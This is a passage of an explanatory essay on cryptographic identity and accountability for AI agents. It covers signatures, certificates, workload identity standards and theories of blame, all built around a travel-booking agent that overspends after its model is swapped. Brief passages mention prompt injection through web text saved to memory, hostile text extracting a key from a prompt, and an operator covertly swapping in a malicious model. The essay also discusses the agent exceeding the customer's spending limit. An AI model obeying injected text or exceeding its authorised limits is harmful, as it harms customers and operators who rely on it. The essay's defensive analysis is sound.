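# Cryptographic identity for AI agents and accountability when the model or prompt changes

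## Keys, certificates and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and other software carries them out, for example by searching, sending messages or placing orders. An agent identity is an identifier for such a program that others can verify cryptographically, usually with a pair of keys. The agent digitally signs its messages, and recipients can confirm that they came from the holder of the key. Websites and email users have relied on these methods since the 1990s. However, the company that runs an agent can replace its model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon without changing the key.

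Suppose a travel company runs a purchasing agent that books flights and signs every order with a key, K. On Monday the agent runs on a model, M1, with written instructions, the prompt P1. On Thursday the company moves it to a newer model, M2, and edits the prompt. On Friday the agent buys a 1,150-euro ticket for a customer who had set a limit of 800 euros. The airline checks the signature on every order, and the signature verifies on all three days.

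The customer wants a refund. The airline wants to know whether the order stands. It is the relying party, the one who receives a signed message and must decide whether to act on it. The travel company is the operator, which runs the agent and controls K. If it suspects the new model, it will have questions for the model supplier, the organisation that provides M2 and perhaps M1. All of them can point to a valid signature, but whether it helps them settle the dispute depends on what it is evidence of.

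### Keys and signatures

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. A computer can quickly derive the public key from the private one, but in a sound scheme, reversing the calculation is impractical.

Signing also needs a hash function, which takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits whether the input is one word or a model file of several hundred gigabytes. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is infeasible, so a digest works as a fingerprint of its input. An operator could hash a prompt or a model file in the same way as an order for a plane ticket.

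Schnorr signatures, the family to which the common Ed25519 scheme belongs, are simple enough to write out. Everyone agrees on a mathematical group and a starting element $g$, chosen so that raising $g$ to a power is easy and finding the power afterwards is hard. The private key is a secret number $x$, and the public key is $y = g^x$. To sign a message $m$, the signer's software does the following:

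1. It picks a fresh random number $k$ and computes $r = g^k$.
2. It hashes $r$ together with the message to get $e = H(r, m)$.
3. It computes $s = k + ex$ (modulo the size of the group) and sends the pair $(r, s)$ as the signature.

The airline recomputes $e$ from $r$ and the message, then tests whether $g^s = r \cdot y^e$. A genuine signature passes because $g^{k+ex} = g^k \cdot (g^x)^e$. If anyone alters the price in the order, $e$ changes and the test fails. Newer schemes use different mathematics, but they also use a private key and a message to produce a signature that anyone with the public key can check.

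That calculation does not use the model or the prompt, so Friday's order would verify just as well if a clerk had typed it. The airline learns only that someone able to use K's private half signed exactly these bytes. It does not learn when they were signed, because any date on the order is part of $m$ and the signer wrote it.

Even this assumes that nobody without the private key can forge a signature. Cryptographers require that an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses still cannot, with any realistic amount of computing, produce a valid signature on a new one. Without that property, K would not work as an identity even on Monday, before anyone changed the model.

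AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026 gave reason to check the assumption for each signature scheme and to recheck it over time. Anthropic's model Claude helped find an attack on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the standards process of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on July 29. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no schemes, saw no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. If K's signature scheme were broken, even older signatures would become weaker evidence, because the travel company could plausibly deny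 having signed Friday's order.

### Certificates and the web of trust

A public key is a long number, and the airline cannot tell whose it is from the number alone. The airline needs a credential, which is a signed statement about a key or its holder. The most familiar kind is the certificate. An issuer, such as a certificate authority, checks that the applicant is who it claims to be. The issuer then uses its own private key to sign a document containing the applicant's name and public key, a serial number, and the certificate's start and end dates. The link the issuer asserts between the key and the name is called a binding.

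When Friday's order arrives with a certificate attached, the airline's software works through these checks:

1. It verifies the issuer's signature on the certificate, using a public key of the issuer that it already holds.
2. It compares the current date with the expiry date.
3. It looks up whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, that is, withdrawn it early.
4. It takes the travel company's public key from the certificate and verifies the signature on the order.

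For the first check, the airline must already trust one key before it can trust another. Software makers therefore ship browsers and operating systems with a list of issuers' keys already installed. Those issuers can certify other issuers, so the software often follows a chain of certificates back to a key on its list. Together, the issuers, certificates and rules form a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

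Expiry limits how long a stolen key or a wrong name can do harm, without anyone having to act. Revocation is faster in principle, but someone has to notice the problem and every relying party has to learn of it.

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, came to use a web of trust, in which users sign one another's keys instead of relying on central issuers. Alice meets Bob, checks that the key he shows her is his, and signs it. Carol has never met Bob, but she trusts Alice to check keys carefully, so her software accepts Bob's key. GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, by default accepts a stranger's key if it has been signed by one person the user fully trusts, or by three people the user trusts only somewhat.

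The two systems differ in who vouches for a key and who chooses which of those parties to trust. In a PKI, a browser maker or an employer usually chooses the issuers for the relying party, who seldom thinks about them. PGP users each make this choice for themselves, which gives them more control but takes much more work. An agent's key could use either system. A certificate authority could certify K for the travel company, or a few airlines that have dealt with the company for years could sign K.

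Neither system would register what happened on Thursday. Suppose an issuer certified in January that K belongs to the travel company. After the change of model, the name is still correct, the company still controls K, and the certificate is valid for months more. Unless the issuer's rules mention models or prompts, the company has done nothing that calls for revocation.

### The parts of an agent

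The parts of an AI agent have different owners, although people speak of "the agent" as one thing. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) separate the agent from the "reasoning model" it consults. In their design, the agent is the surrounding software, which may query the model several times during a task, each time with new data or prompts. A finer breakdown helps in the travel company's case.

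| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output | The model supplier, if the operator reaches the model over an API; anyone who holds the file, if the weights are open |
| Fine-tune | Further training that adjusts the weights for a task or a style | The operator, on open weights or through a supplier's fine-tuning service; the supplier |
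| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of any request | The operator, at any moment; a supplier may add text of its own |
| Tools | Outside functions the agent can call, such as a fare search or a payment service | The operator chooses them; whoever runs a tool can alter how it behaves |
| Memory | Stored notes and past exchanges that go back into the model's input | The agent, as it runs; the operator; indirectly, anyone whose text the agent reads |
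| Surrounding software | The code that feeds the model, runs the tools, enforces limits and sends messages, often called a harness | The operator, or the vendor whose framework the operator uses |

An API (application programming interface) here means a connection over which the operator sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back. Operators usually also control the sampling settings, which determine how random the model's choice of words is. The agent's configuration is all of this together at a given moment. A swap is any replacement of part of the configuration while the key stays the same.

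Thursday's swap was deliberate, and the travel company could presumably produce a record of it. Other changes need no decision by the operator. Suppliers sometimes offer a model under a general name that points to the current version, so the weights behind M2 could change without the travel company doing anything. The firm behind the fare search might start quoting prices without tax. A hotel's web page might contain text written to look like instructions, which is known as prompt injection, and the agent might save some of it to memory. The operator may therefore be unable to reconstruct the exact state of the agent that placed Friday's order, and an operator that only rents a model over an API never sees the weights.

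The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effects. Perhaps P1 contained an instruction never to exceed the customer's limit, and Thursday's edit added a line about preferring direct flights even at a somewhat higher price. That one line could explain the 1,150 euros better than the move from M1 to M2. Or the fault could lie in the harness, if it lacked ordinary code to compare the fare with the limit and stop the booking whatever the model proposed.

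### Who holds the key

A language model takes in text and puts out text (or other data, such as images). When the travel agent buys a ticket, M2 outputs a structured request meaning "book this flight at this price". The harness reads the request, applies any checks the company has written, and turns it into an order in the airline's format. It passes the order to a key store, which computes the signature and returns it. The harness then sends the order and the signature to the airline. The key store may be a tamper-resistant device, a cloud service, or just a file on disk with restricted access.

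The model normally doesn't sign anything. Neither M1 nor M2 ever had K, so the company could swap one for the other without anyone thinking about keys. An operator could paste the private key into the prompt, but that would be reckless, because hostile text may induce the model to print its instructions, including the key.

Any person or program with access to the key store can therefore get a valid signature from it. That might be a second agent at the same company, an engineer running a test on the live system, or an intruder who has taken over the harness. A careful operator restricts which programs can call the key store and logs each call, but the airline doesn't see the restrictions or the log.

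Many agents have no signing key and instead carry API keys or bearer tokens, which are secret strings that work for whoever presents them. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that these strings do not prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A signing key is an improvement because the airline receives $(r, s)$ but never the secret $x$, so it cannot leak $x$ or use it to place orders in the travel company's name. But a signature made with K does not prove which program asked for it, let alone which model that program had consulted.

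### Why the demand comes now

NIST's immediate worry is that people have been sharing their own passwords and accounts with agents. When an agent logs in as its user, nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, told a conference on August 10 that agents will handle data just as users and devices do, and that success depends on starting with "a common identity system". He said the government had no unified system across agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) summed up the need as a digital birth certificate for agents.

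The NIST concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In it, Booth and colleagues leave open whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or vary with the task, whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisations, and how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Their planned project starts with agents inside a single enterprise and sets aside external agents from untrusted sources, so an airline that takes orders from other companies' agents would have to wait for a later round.

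The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents in several sessions at IETF 127 in San Francisco. One session covered how to trace actions that agents take on people's behalf. Kühlewind (2026) requested it in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that agents working across many services and organisations make auditing and accountability harder.

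The identity specialist Heather Flanagan wrote about the meeting afterwards in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026). Flanagan argues that perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent is to settle liability when something goes wrong, and the first example is an agent that books a trip and goes over budget. Flanagan also reports a discussion of the difference between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance, which engineers have often blurred. But the travel company's agent could have been the same software on Monday and Friday, and even the same running instance, with a different model answering its calls. Identifiers for the software and the instance would both have stayed the same through Thursday, unless someone had designed them to change with the model.

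## What accountability requires

The travel company could refund the extra 350 euros without ever explaining why its agent overspent. It is not obvious that this would make the company accountable. Political scientists, philosophers and cryptographers define accountability differently, and whether the refund is enough depends on the definition.

### An actor and a forum

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word "accountability" to a dustbin filled with good intentions and proposed a narrow definition for studying European institutions. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist.

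If the travel company chose to post an account of Friday's mistake on its website, Bovens would call that transparency rather than accountability, because no particular forum could question the company about it. An inquiry also fails to meet the definition if it cannot lead to consequences, though none need actually follow. Consequences range from a fine to bad press, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may only report and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

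Many actors answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court hearing the customer's claim would care about the 800-euro limit, and the airline about whether the order binds the company. A regulator might ask how the company tests a new model before letting it spend money.

### Many hands

Forums face the opposite difficulty when so many people contributed to an outcome that nobody can tell who should answer for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would make this problem of many hands worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returned to the warning. Nissenbaum took from Joel Feinberg the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by a faulty action. When many people are involved, those closest to the harm may have done nothing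 faulty, and whoever made the bad decision may be several organisations away.

Friday's order fits this description. The supplier trained M2, an employee edited the prompt, a programmer left out a price check, and another firm ran the fare search. Each might honestly say that the ticket would have been fine if the others had done their jobs. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning adds to the problem because a product often contains a pre-trained model that many people built for general use rather than for that particular product.

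Nissenbaum described three other barriers, and the travel company could use any of them to avoid accountability. It could call the overspend a bug of the kind all software has. It could blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Or it could point to terms of service that disclaim liability. The bullet comparison is a reason to look for a person or organisation to be Bovens's actor, even when people say that "the agent" bought the ticket.

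Bovens also describes three ways a forum can handle the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, as courts often do, without asking which official did what. It can hold the person at the top to account, who then calls subordinates to account in turn. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the fairest, though it takes far more investigation.

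### Fair and complete verdicts

Cryptographers have tried to state precisely when a verdict is justified. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, had in mind protocols for voting, auctions and contract signing, in which everyone relies on authorities that might cheat. Their definition uses a judge, $J$, a procedure that examines the evidence from one run of the protocol and may issue a verdict. A verdict combines statements such as $\mathrm{dis}(A)$, meaning that party $A$ broke the protocol. For each goal, the designers write a constraint of the form

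$$\alpha \Rightarrow \psi_1 \mid \psi_2 \mid \dots \mid \psi_k$$

where $\alpha$ is the set of runs in which the goal fails, and each $\psi_i$ is a verdict that would be specific enough. The judge must satisfy two conditions:

- Fairness: every verdict is true, so $J$ never blames a party that followed the protocol.
- Completeness: in every run in $\alpha$, $J$ issues a verdict that implies at least one of the $\psi_i$.

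A judge that never blames anybody is fair, and one that always blames everybody is complete, so neither condition is worth much alone.

Verdicts also differ in strength. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, contrast the verdict $\mathrm{dis}(A) \wedge \mathrm{dis}(B)$, which means that both A and B are guilty, with $\mathrm{dis}(A) \vee \mathrm{dis}(B)$, which means only that at least one of them is. Individual accountability, the strongest level, requires the judge to identify specific parties who all misbehaved.

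Suppose the rule for Friday is that the travel company must never sign an order above the customer's limit. A judge $J$ who has the signed order and proof of the limit can issue $\mathrm{dis}(\text{company})$ without knowing anything about M1 or M2. Now suppose each party has its own rule: the company must run the prompt it declared, the supplier must deliver the model it described, and the fare search must return full prices. From the signature alone, $J$ can say at most that one of the three broke its rule. Naming one would be a guess and so violate fairness, while naming none would violate completeness if the constraint requires a name.

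Even the vague verdict may be false, because all three could have followed their rules while M2 misread the limit. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015), which develops a causal basis for blame in security protocols, requires that no violation be possible when every party runs its prescribed program. A language model that respects the limit 999 times in 1,000 does not meet this condition, but a line of code that blocks any fare above the limit would, if the fare it checks is correct. Whether a fair and complete judge can exist therefore depends partly on how the parties write the rules.

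The formal notion of guilt can also be harsher than the everyday one. In Graf and colleagues' model, a party counts as dishonest once an attacker controls it. If an intruder had taken over the travel company's systems, $\mathrm{dis}(\text{company})$ would still be a fair verdict, although a court would probably want more information before holding the company responsible.

Later definitions rely more directly on causes. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) calls a protocol accountable if it can always determine which parties caused a violation. This definition does not require the protocol to detect every cheat, because parties cannot monitor one another completely. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) uses a similar causal definition to study public logs of web certificates. Under this kind of definition, if an accountable protocol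 blames nobody, its security goal must have held.

After a protocol identifies a culprit, someone outside it still has to act. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) covers the consequences of a violation as well as cases in which the culprit stays anonymous. Under its working definition, an entity is accountable for obeying a policy if every violation carries some chance of punishment. The paper illustrates automatic punishment with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who misstate what the item is worth to them can expect to do worse, even though nobody learns who did it or that it happened.

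An anonymous operator could leave a deposit that software pays out whenever its agent exceeds a spending limit. Feigenbaum and colleagues' definition would count that operator as accountable, but Bovens's would not, because the operator has paid without explaining anything. An explanation seems worth requiring for AI agents, since a payment doesn't show whether the agent will overspend again. Accountability in this fuller sense means that an identified party must answer for an action to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

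### Attribution, non-repudiation, traceability and liability

*Distributed Security* (2026) lists attribution, evidence and punishment as separate requirements of an accountable system. A system can meet one of them without meeting the others, yet people often use "accountability" to mean only part of what is required.

Attribution links an act to an actor, but it does not ensure that the actor is held accountable. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method of attribution for agents that run on a vendor's model and carry no identifier of their own. An investigator exposes the agent to distinctive content, called a canary, and the vendor searches its logs for that content to find the session and the account. If the account belongs to a fraud ring in a country whose courts will not act against it, the ring has been identified but still does not have to answer for what it did.

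Non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny having signed a message. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) counts it among the basic functions of an agent's cryptographic identity. A hotel chain's agent might send a thousand signed cancellations on the night before a festival. The chain could admit that they are genuine, then point to booking terms that let it cancel without giving a reason. The guests would be able to prove that the cancellations were genuine, but they would have no way to demand an explanation.

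Traceability means being able to follow an outcome back through the steps that produced it. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the trail runs from a signed act through a chain of delegated tokens to a master key, and then to a human principal. A lender could keep equally good records of every loan its agent refuses, but nobody has to answer for the refusals if applicants have no right to see the records, no regulator asks for them, and the lender's staff never read them.

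Legal liability obliges a party to bear the cost of a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate liability with responsibility. If the travel company's insurer pays every claim under 500 euros without investigating, the customer gets a refund, but the agent may do the same thing next week. A lawsuit would differ because a court is one of Bovens's forums.

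Attribution has a special role among the four, at least where the law is involved. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an agent commits fraud or breaks a contract, only a reliable way to trace the act to a specific legal person carries legal force. The paper points out that even complete monitoring of an anonymous agent does not identify a defendant. A bad reputation does not compensate a victim, and no set of restrictions prevents every harm.

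Their paper describes a Chinese national system, due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, that keeps this path closed most of the time. The Ministry of Public Security holds the verified identities, and a separate government body, the State Information Center, holds the links between agents and pseudonyms. An airline dealing with an agent would see neither. To find the owner, a legal authority would have to compel both bodies to disclose their records. An owner can thus be answerable to a court while staying anonymous to the party that receives the signature. They concede that the system may lead to the wrong person, since one person can register an agent as a front for another.

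### Five questions for an investigator

When an agent causes harm, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators need to find out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. If the system can change behind its key, they have at least five things to ask:

1. Who controlled the key? On Friday this was presumably the travel company, unless someone else had reached the key store.
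2. Who authorised the act? The customer authorised a ticket for up to 800 euros, and the company authorised its agent to buy tickets. Perhaps nobody authorised one for 1,150.
3. What configuration was running? M2 and the edited prompt were only part of it.
4. Why did it act so? The cause might lie in the edited prompt, the fare search or M2 itself.
5. Who can stop it or make it good? The company can restore the old prompt and pay a refund. Correcting M2 for everyone who uses it is up to the supplier, and the airline would have to cancel the ticket.

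Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Whoever controls a key can use it for acts that nobody approved. An exact record of the configuration might not explain the purchase, because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). The party best placed to repair the damage may have played no part in causing it.

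### The operator argument and the explanation argument

One line of reasoning makes the signature enough to preserve accountability through a swap. It can be called the operator argument:

1. A valid signature ties the act to a key.
2. A credential ties the key to an operator.
3. Some forum can make the operator explain itself and face consequences.
4. The operator must answer for whatever it runs behind the key, whichever model that is.

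The travel company is therefore as accountable for Friday's order as it would have been on Monday. *How to Count AIs* makes a similar argument about "A-corps", a proposed corporate form for AI agents. Outsiders can check that an A-corp authorised a transfer without deciding whether "the same" AI persists over time. Bovens's corporate strategy works similarly, since a court can hold a ministry liable without working out which civil servant drafted the letter. Blame also does not always require having caused the harm oneself. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* allows that someone responsible for another agent's actions may take the blame for them.

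The opposing view, the explanation argument, begins with the obligation to explain:

1. To answer for an act, a party has to explain why it happened.
2. Explaining why it happened means finding its cause.
3. The cause of an agent's act lies in its configuration and its inputs.
4. A signature on the act records neither.

If this is right, a signature alone cannot make anyone accountable. Unless the company kept another record of what was running on Friday, nobody could fully answer for the order. Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, supports the link between accountability and causes, since Olsen's list of what accountability involves includes establishing facts and assigning causality.

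The two arguments bear on the five questions in different ways.

| Question | Operator argument | Explanation argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the key? | Assumes it was the operator | Does not depend on it |
| Who authorised the act? | Holds the operator to the act even if nobody approved it | Needs the instructions, as part of the agent's inputs |
| What configuration was running? | Leaves this to the operator | Needs a record of it |
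| Why did it act so? | Leaves the operator to find out | Makes an answer a condition of accountability |
| Who can stop it or make it good? | The operator, if a forum can reach it | Gives no answer, though a lasting repair may require knowing the cause |

The operator argument and the explanation argument give different results if the company admits that the order was its own, pays the refund and truthfully says it doesn't know what went wrong. A defender of the operator argument would say that the company has been accountable, but under the explanation argument it must also explain the error.

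In Bovens's account, an actor explains its own conduct. The company's conduct includes changing the model on Thursday, testing it or not, and letting it spend money without a price check. Similarly, a minister answering for an official's mistake describes how the ministry trained and supervised the official, and isn't expected to explain the official's thinking. On this reading, requiring a party to explain "why it happened" is too demanding, and ordinary business records might be enough. But supervision has to respond to causes, and a company that cannot tell a bad prompt from a bad model does not know which to change.

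Finding the cause can also take more than a complete log. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* analyses a case in which a user accepts an attacker's key after three notaries vouch for it, although two would have been enough. It finds three minimal causes, each involving a different pair of notaries. The log alone can't show this, because it depends on what would have happened if one notary had not taken part. For Friday's order, the corresponding test is whether M1 would have bought the same ticket with the edited prompt, and whether M2 would have bought it with the old one. The company can run that test only if it still has both models, both prompts and the inputs, and it would need to run it many times because a model's output is partly random.

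Conventional programs are easier to audit. *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation* (Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi) describes systems that keep tamper-evident logs of their computations, so that an outside auditor can repeat them and compare the results. But a company that rents its model usually cannot repeat the model's computations without the supplier's help.

The operator argument also has doubtful premises. A thief can use a stolen key, a credential can name someone standing in for the real operator, and an operator can be bankrupt or out of reach. The argument also assumes that an operator must answer for whatever it runs. A court or a contract has to establish that rule, and it may seem harsh on a company whose supplier changed the model without notice. A defender can reply that the company should answer to the customer first and then hold the supplier to account, as Bovens's middle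 managers answer to those above them and question those below. But to win its dispute with the supplier, the company would have to show that the fault lay in M2, which takes the evidence required under the explanation argument.

An operator could design its system to include a digest of its configuration in every order it signs. The airline would then have a record of what the company claimed to be running on Friday, but it would still need a reason to believe the claim.

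## What a signed agent identity attests

Computer scientists worked out how far a recipient can rely on a signed claim before companies ran AI agents. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) set out a small logic for deciding who is behind a message, and they built a working system on it at Digital Equipment Corporation. The logic can be used to define a binding exactly and to explain why a credential can be good evidence about the company behind a key but poor evidence about the model.

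### The "speaks for" relation

The logic deals with principals and the statements they make. A principal can be a person, a company, a machine, a role such as "system administrator", or a channel that carries messages, such as a cryptographic key. Only channels deliver statements to a computer directly, so when Friday's order $o$ verifies under $K$, the airline can write "$K$ says $o$". "Says" is a technical term here and doesn't imply speech.

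The airline wants to get from K to somebody it knows. Principal $A$ speaks for principal $B$, written $A \Rightarrow B$, if $A$'s saying something means we can believe that $B$ says it too. (The arrow does not mean "implies", as it did in the accountability constraints above.) Two rules do most of the work:

- Speaking for: if $A \Rightarrow B$ and $A$ says $s$, then $B$ says $s$.
- Handoff: if $B$ says $(A \Rightarrow B)$, then $A \Rightarrow B$.

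The handoff rule lets a principal appoint its own representatives. Anyone who already speaks for $B$ can appoint more of them, and certificate authorities depend on this. A certificate is a statement of the form

$$K_{CA} \text{ says } (K \Rightarrow N)$$

in which the issuer's key $K_{CA}$ vouches that key $K$ speaks for the name $N$. The part in brackets is the binding. The airline can use it only if it already accepts that $K_{CA} \Rightarrow N$, so that the issuer itself speaks for $N$. Lampson and colleagues admit that this may seem too strong. But an issuer that can vouch for any key as N's could vouch for one of its own and sign whatever it liked in N's name.

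With $T$ for the travel company, the airline can reason about Friday's order as follows:

1. $K$ says $o$, because the signature verifies.
2. $K_{CA}$ says $(K \Rightarrow T)$, because the certificate verifies.
3. $K_{CA} \Rightarrow T$. The airline assumes this when it trusts the issuer.
4. $K \Rightarrow T$, from steps 2 and 3 by handoff.
5. $T$ says $o$, from steps 1 and 4.

The conclusion holds only until the shortest-lived statement behind it expires. As Lampson and colleagues explain, "$T$ says $o$" means only that the airline can proceed as though $T$ had uttered $o$. $T$ may never have uttered or even seen it, so nobody at the travel company need have looked at Friday's order. This suits the operator argument, since the derivation reaches the operator without passing through a model.

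### From a statement to a fact

The logic lets the airline infer $s$ from "$T$ says $s$" only when $s$ is about who may speak for $T$. If the order includes the line "the customer approved 1,150 euros", the airline learns only that the company says the customer approved that amount. A field that reads "model: M2" likewise establishes only that the company says the model is M2.

A certificate authority's signature on the model field would not change this. The airline would know only that the authority says the agent runs M2. The airline can trust the authority to check company names without trusting it about models, which the authority may be unable to inspect. The airline would need a separate reason to think that the authority knows which model the travel company is running and would report it honestly.

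Lampson and colleagues considered software as well as people. In their system, a machine $A$ running a program $P$ can make statements as "$A$ as $P$", which they define as $A$ quoting $P$. They warn that a principal that quotes another may be mistaken or lying. Because program files are long, they let a digest of the file stand in for the program, much as an operator might now use a configuration digest. So if the travel company signs Friday's order as "$T$ as M2", the airline has the company's claim that M2 produced it. Lampson and colleagues accept that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust it to report truthfully which program it is running. In their system, the owner of a file decided which machines to trust. An airline that takes orders from thousands of strangers' agents has little basis for deciding this.

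This design allows the model to be swapped. Lampson and colleagues wanted names to stay fixed while the things behind them changed, as when different people hold the authority of the same job position at different times. The travel company can replace M1 with M2 and keep using K, just as it can hire a new booking clerk. The airline makes a mistake only if it assumes that K identifies the particular model.

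### Keys that name nobody

Without a certificate, the airline has only step 1. It can tell that the same key signed Monday's and Friday's orders, which at least helps it recognise a returning customer. Many agents don't provide even this evidence. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys. In Lampson and colleagues' terms, a shared key "speaks for" the whole group that knows it, so a message sent with it could have come from any member.

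A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a standard way to give a key pair a lasting name without a central registrar. The subject creates the identifier, usually from a public key, so the signer and the subject are the same party. Software can use the identifier to retrieve a DID document, which lists the subject's public keys and the network addresses of its services. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours DIDs for agents because operators can copy and retire agents faster than a registrar could track them. The paper also assumes that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. It describes an operator that registers a DID, earns a good reputation under it, and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. The DID remains valid because it never bound the key to a model.

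An issuer can attach more information to a DID by signing a verifiable credential, a standard format for claims about a subject. MCP-I, a specification donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) in March 2026, applies DIDs and verifiable credentials to agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. An issuer might certify that a DID belongs to the travel company, or that the agent behind it runs M2. Some proposals also put a digest of the model in the DID document. The format does not determine how reliable these claims are, so a relying party has to ask who made each one and how they could know.

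### Names for running software

Large companies run thousands of programs that call one another, and many can be identified using SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open specification. It defines a workload as a single piece of software, deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, though many copies may run at once. Each workload gets an identifier that joins the name of a trust domain, such as a company or department, to a name for the workload, such as "billing/payments". An authority inside the trust domain signs a short-lived credential containing that one identifier, either as a certificate or as a token. The newest token version, *WIT-SVID*, requires the subject field to hold the workload's identifier and adds no new fields to the underlying format, so it has little room for other information.

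The issuer does check something before it signs. SPIRE, a widely used implementation, works from conditions that the operator registers in advance, called selectors. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A small SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document from the cloud provider.
2. A workload on that machine asks the SPIRE program for its identity.
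3. The SPIRE program asks the operating system about the process that is calling, such as which user account it runs under and where its file is stored.
4. It compares the answers with the selectors and hands over the matching credential.

An intruder's program on the same machine therefore can't simply request the booking agent's credential. But these are facts about the process, and Thursday's change of model could have left them all unchanged. SPIRE would then have kept renewing the credential. SPIFFE's definition mentions a particular configuration, but the credential does not record one.

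An operator can set stricter conditions for issuing a credential. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a selector for the ID of a Docker image, the package of files from which a container runs. If the company kept its prompt or a set of open weights inside the image, changing them would produce a new image ID, and SPIRE would not issue the agent a credential until someone registered the new image. This is a useful internal control, but the airline would learn nothing from it, because the credential still contains only the workload's name and the company can register the new image under the old name.

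The IETF's group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is extending this approach to systems that span several organisations. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) treats a workload as a logical entity rather than a running process. Its identifier may stand for that entity, for a service made up of several workloads, or for one running instance, and recipients must interpret it by the rules of the trust domain that issued it. A travel company could give every new model a new identifier or keep the same identifier for ten years. The airline can't tell from the identifier which policy the company has chosen, so it would have to know the policy and trust the company to follow it.

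Current IETF work on agents builds on the same foundations. The WIMSE group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), and has since replaced it with its own version. According to API Evangelist's summary of the same title, the draft treats an agent as a workload with exactly one WIMSE identifier and binds that identifier to short-lived credentials. Issuers grant these credentials based on attestation evidence, which is signed evidence about the machine or software requesting them.

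Otsuka and colleagues describe two additions in an early version. First, the agent signs details of each request with its private key, so a thief can't reuse a copied token without that key. This would protect the travel company against theft. Second, the agent's credentials tie it to a human or organisational owner, which would help the airline find the company. Neither addition would have let the airline detect Thursday's change.

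### Descriptions that operators write

Agents from different companies also need to find each other and learn what each can do. In A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol from Google, an operator publishes an Agent Card, a file containing the agent's name, network address, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card so that readers can confirm nobody altered it afterwards.

Here the operator is both the signer and the source of every claim. Otsuka and colleagues object that no third party vouches for the model's origin or the agent's behaviour, so a dishonest or careless operator can publish any card it likes. If the airline downloads the card from the travel company's website, the site's certificate gives it some assurance about who published the card, but none about whether the agent books flights within budget.

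A self-declared card can still help with accountability, even though nobody checked its promises when the company made them. Suppose the company's card promised that the agent never exceeds a customer's limit. The customer could show a court the signed promise and a signed order that broke it, and the court could ask the company to explain both. The card would not help much in finding the cause, since the fields that Otsuka and colleagues list do not include the model or the prompt.

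### Permission from a user

None of these credentials shows whether the customer agreed to 1,150 euros. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, take up this problem. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has given it permission for the action. They build on OAuth 2.0, with which people let one online service use another on their behalf, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who has logged in. Their design uses three tokens:

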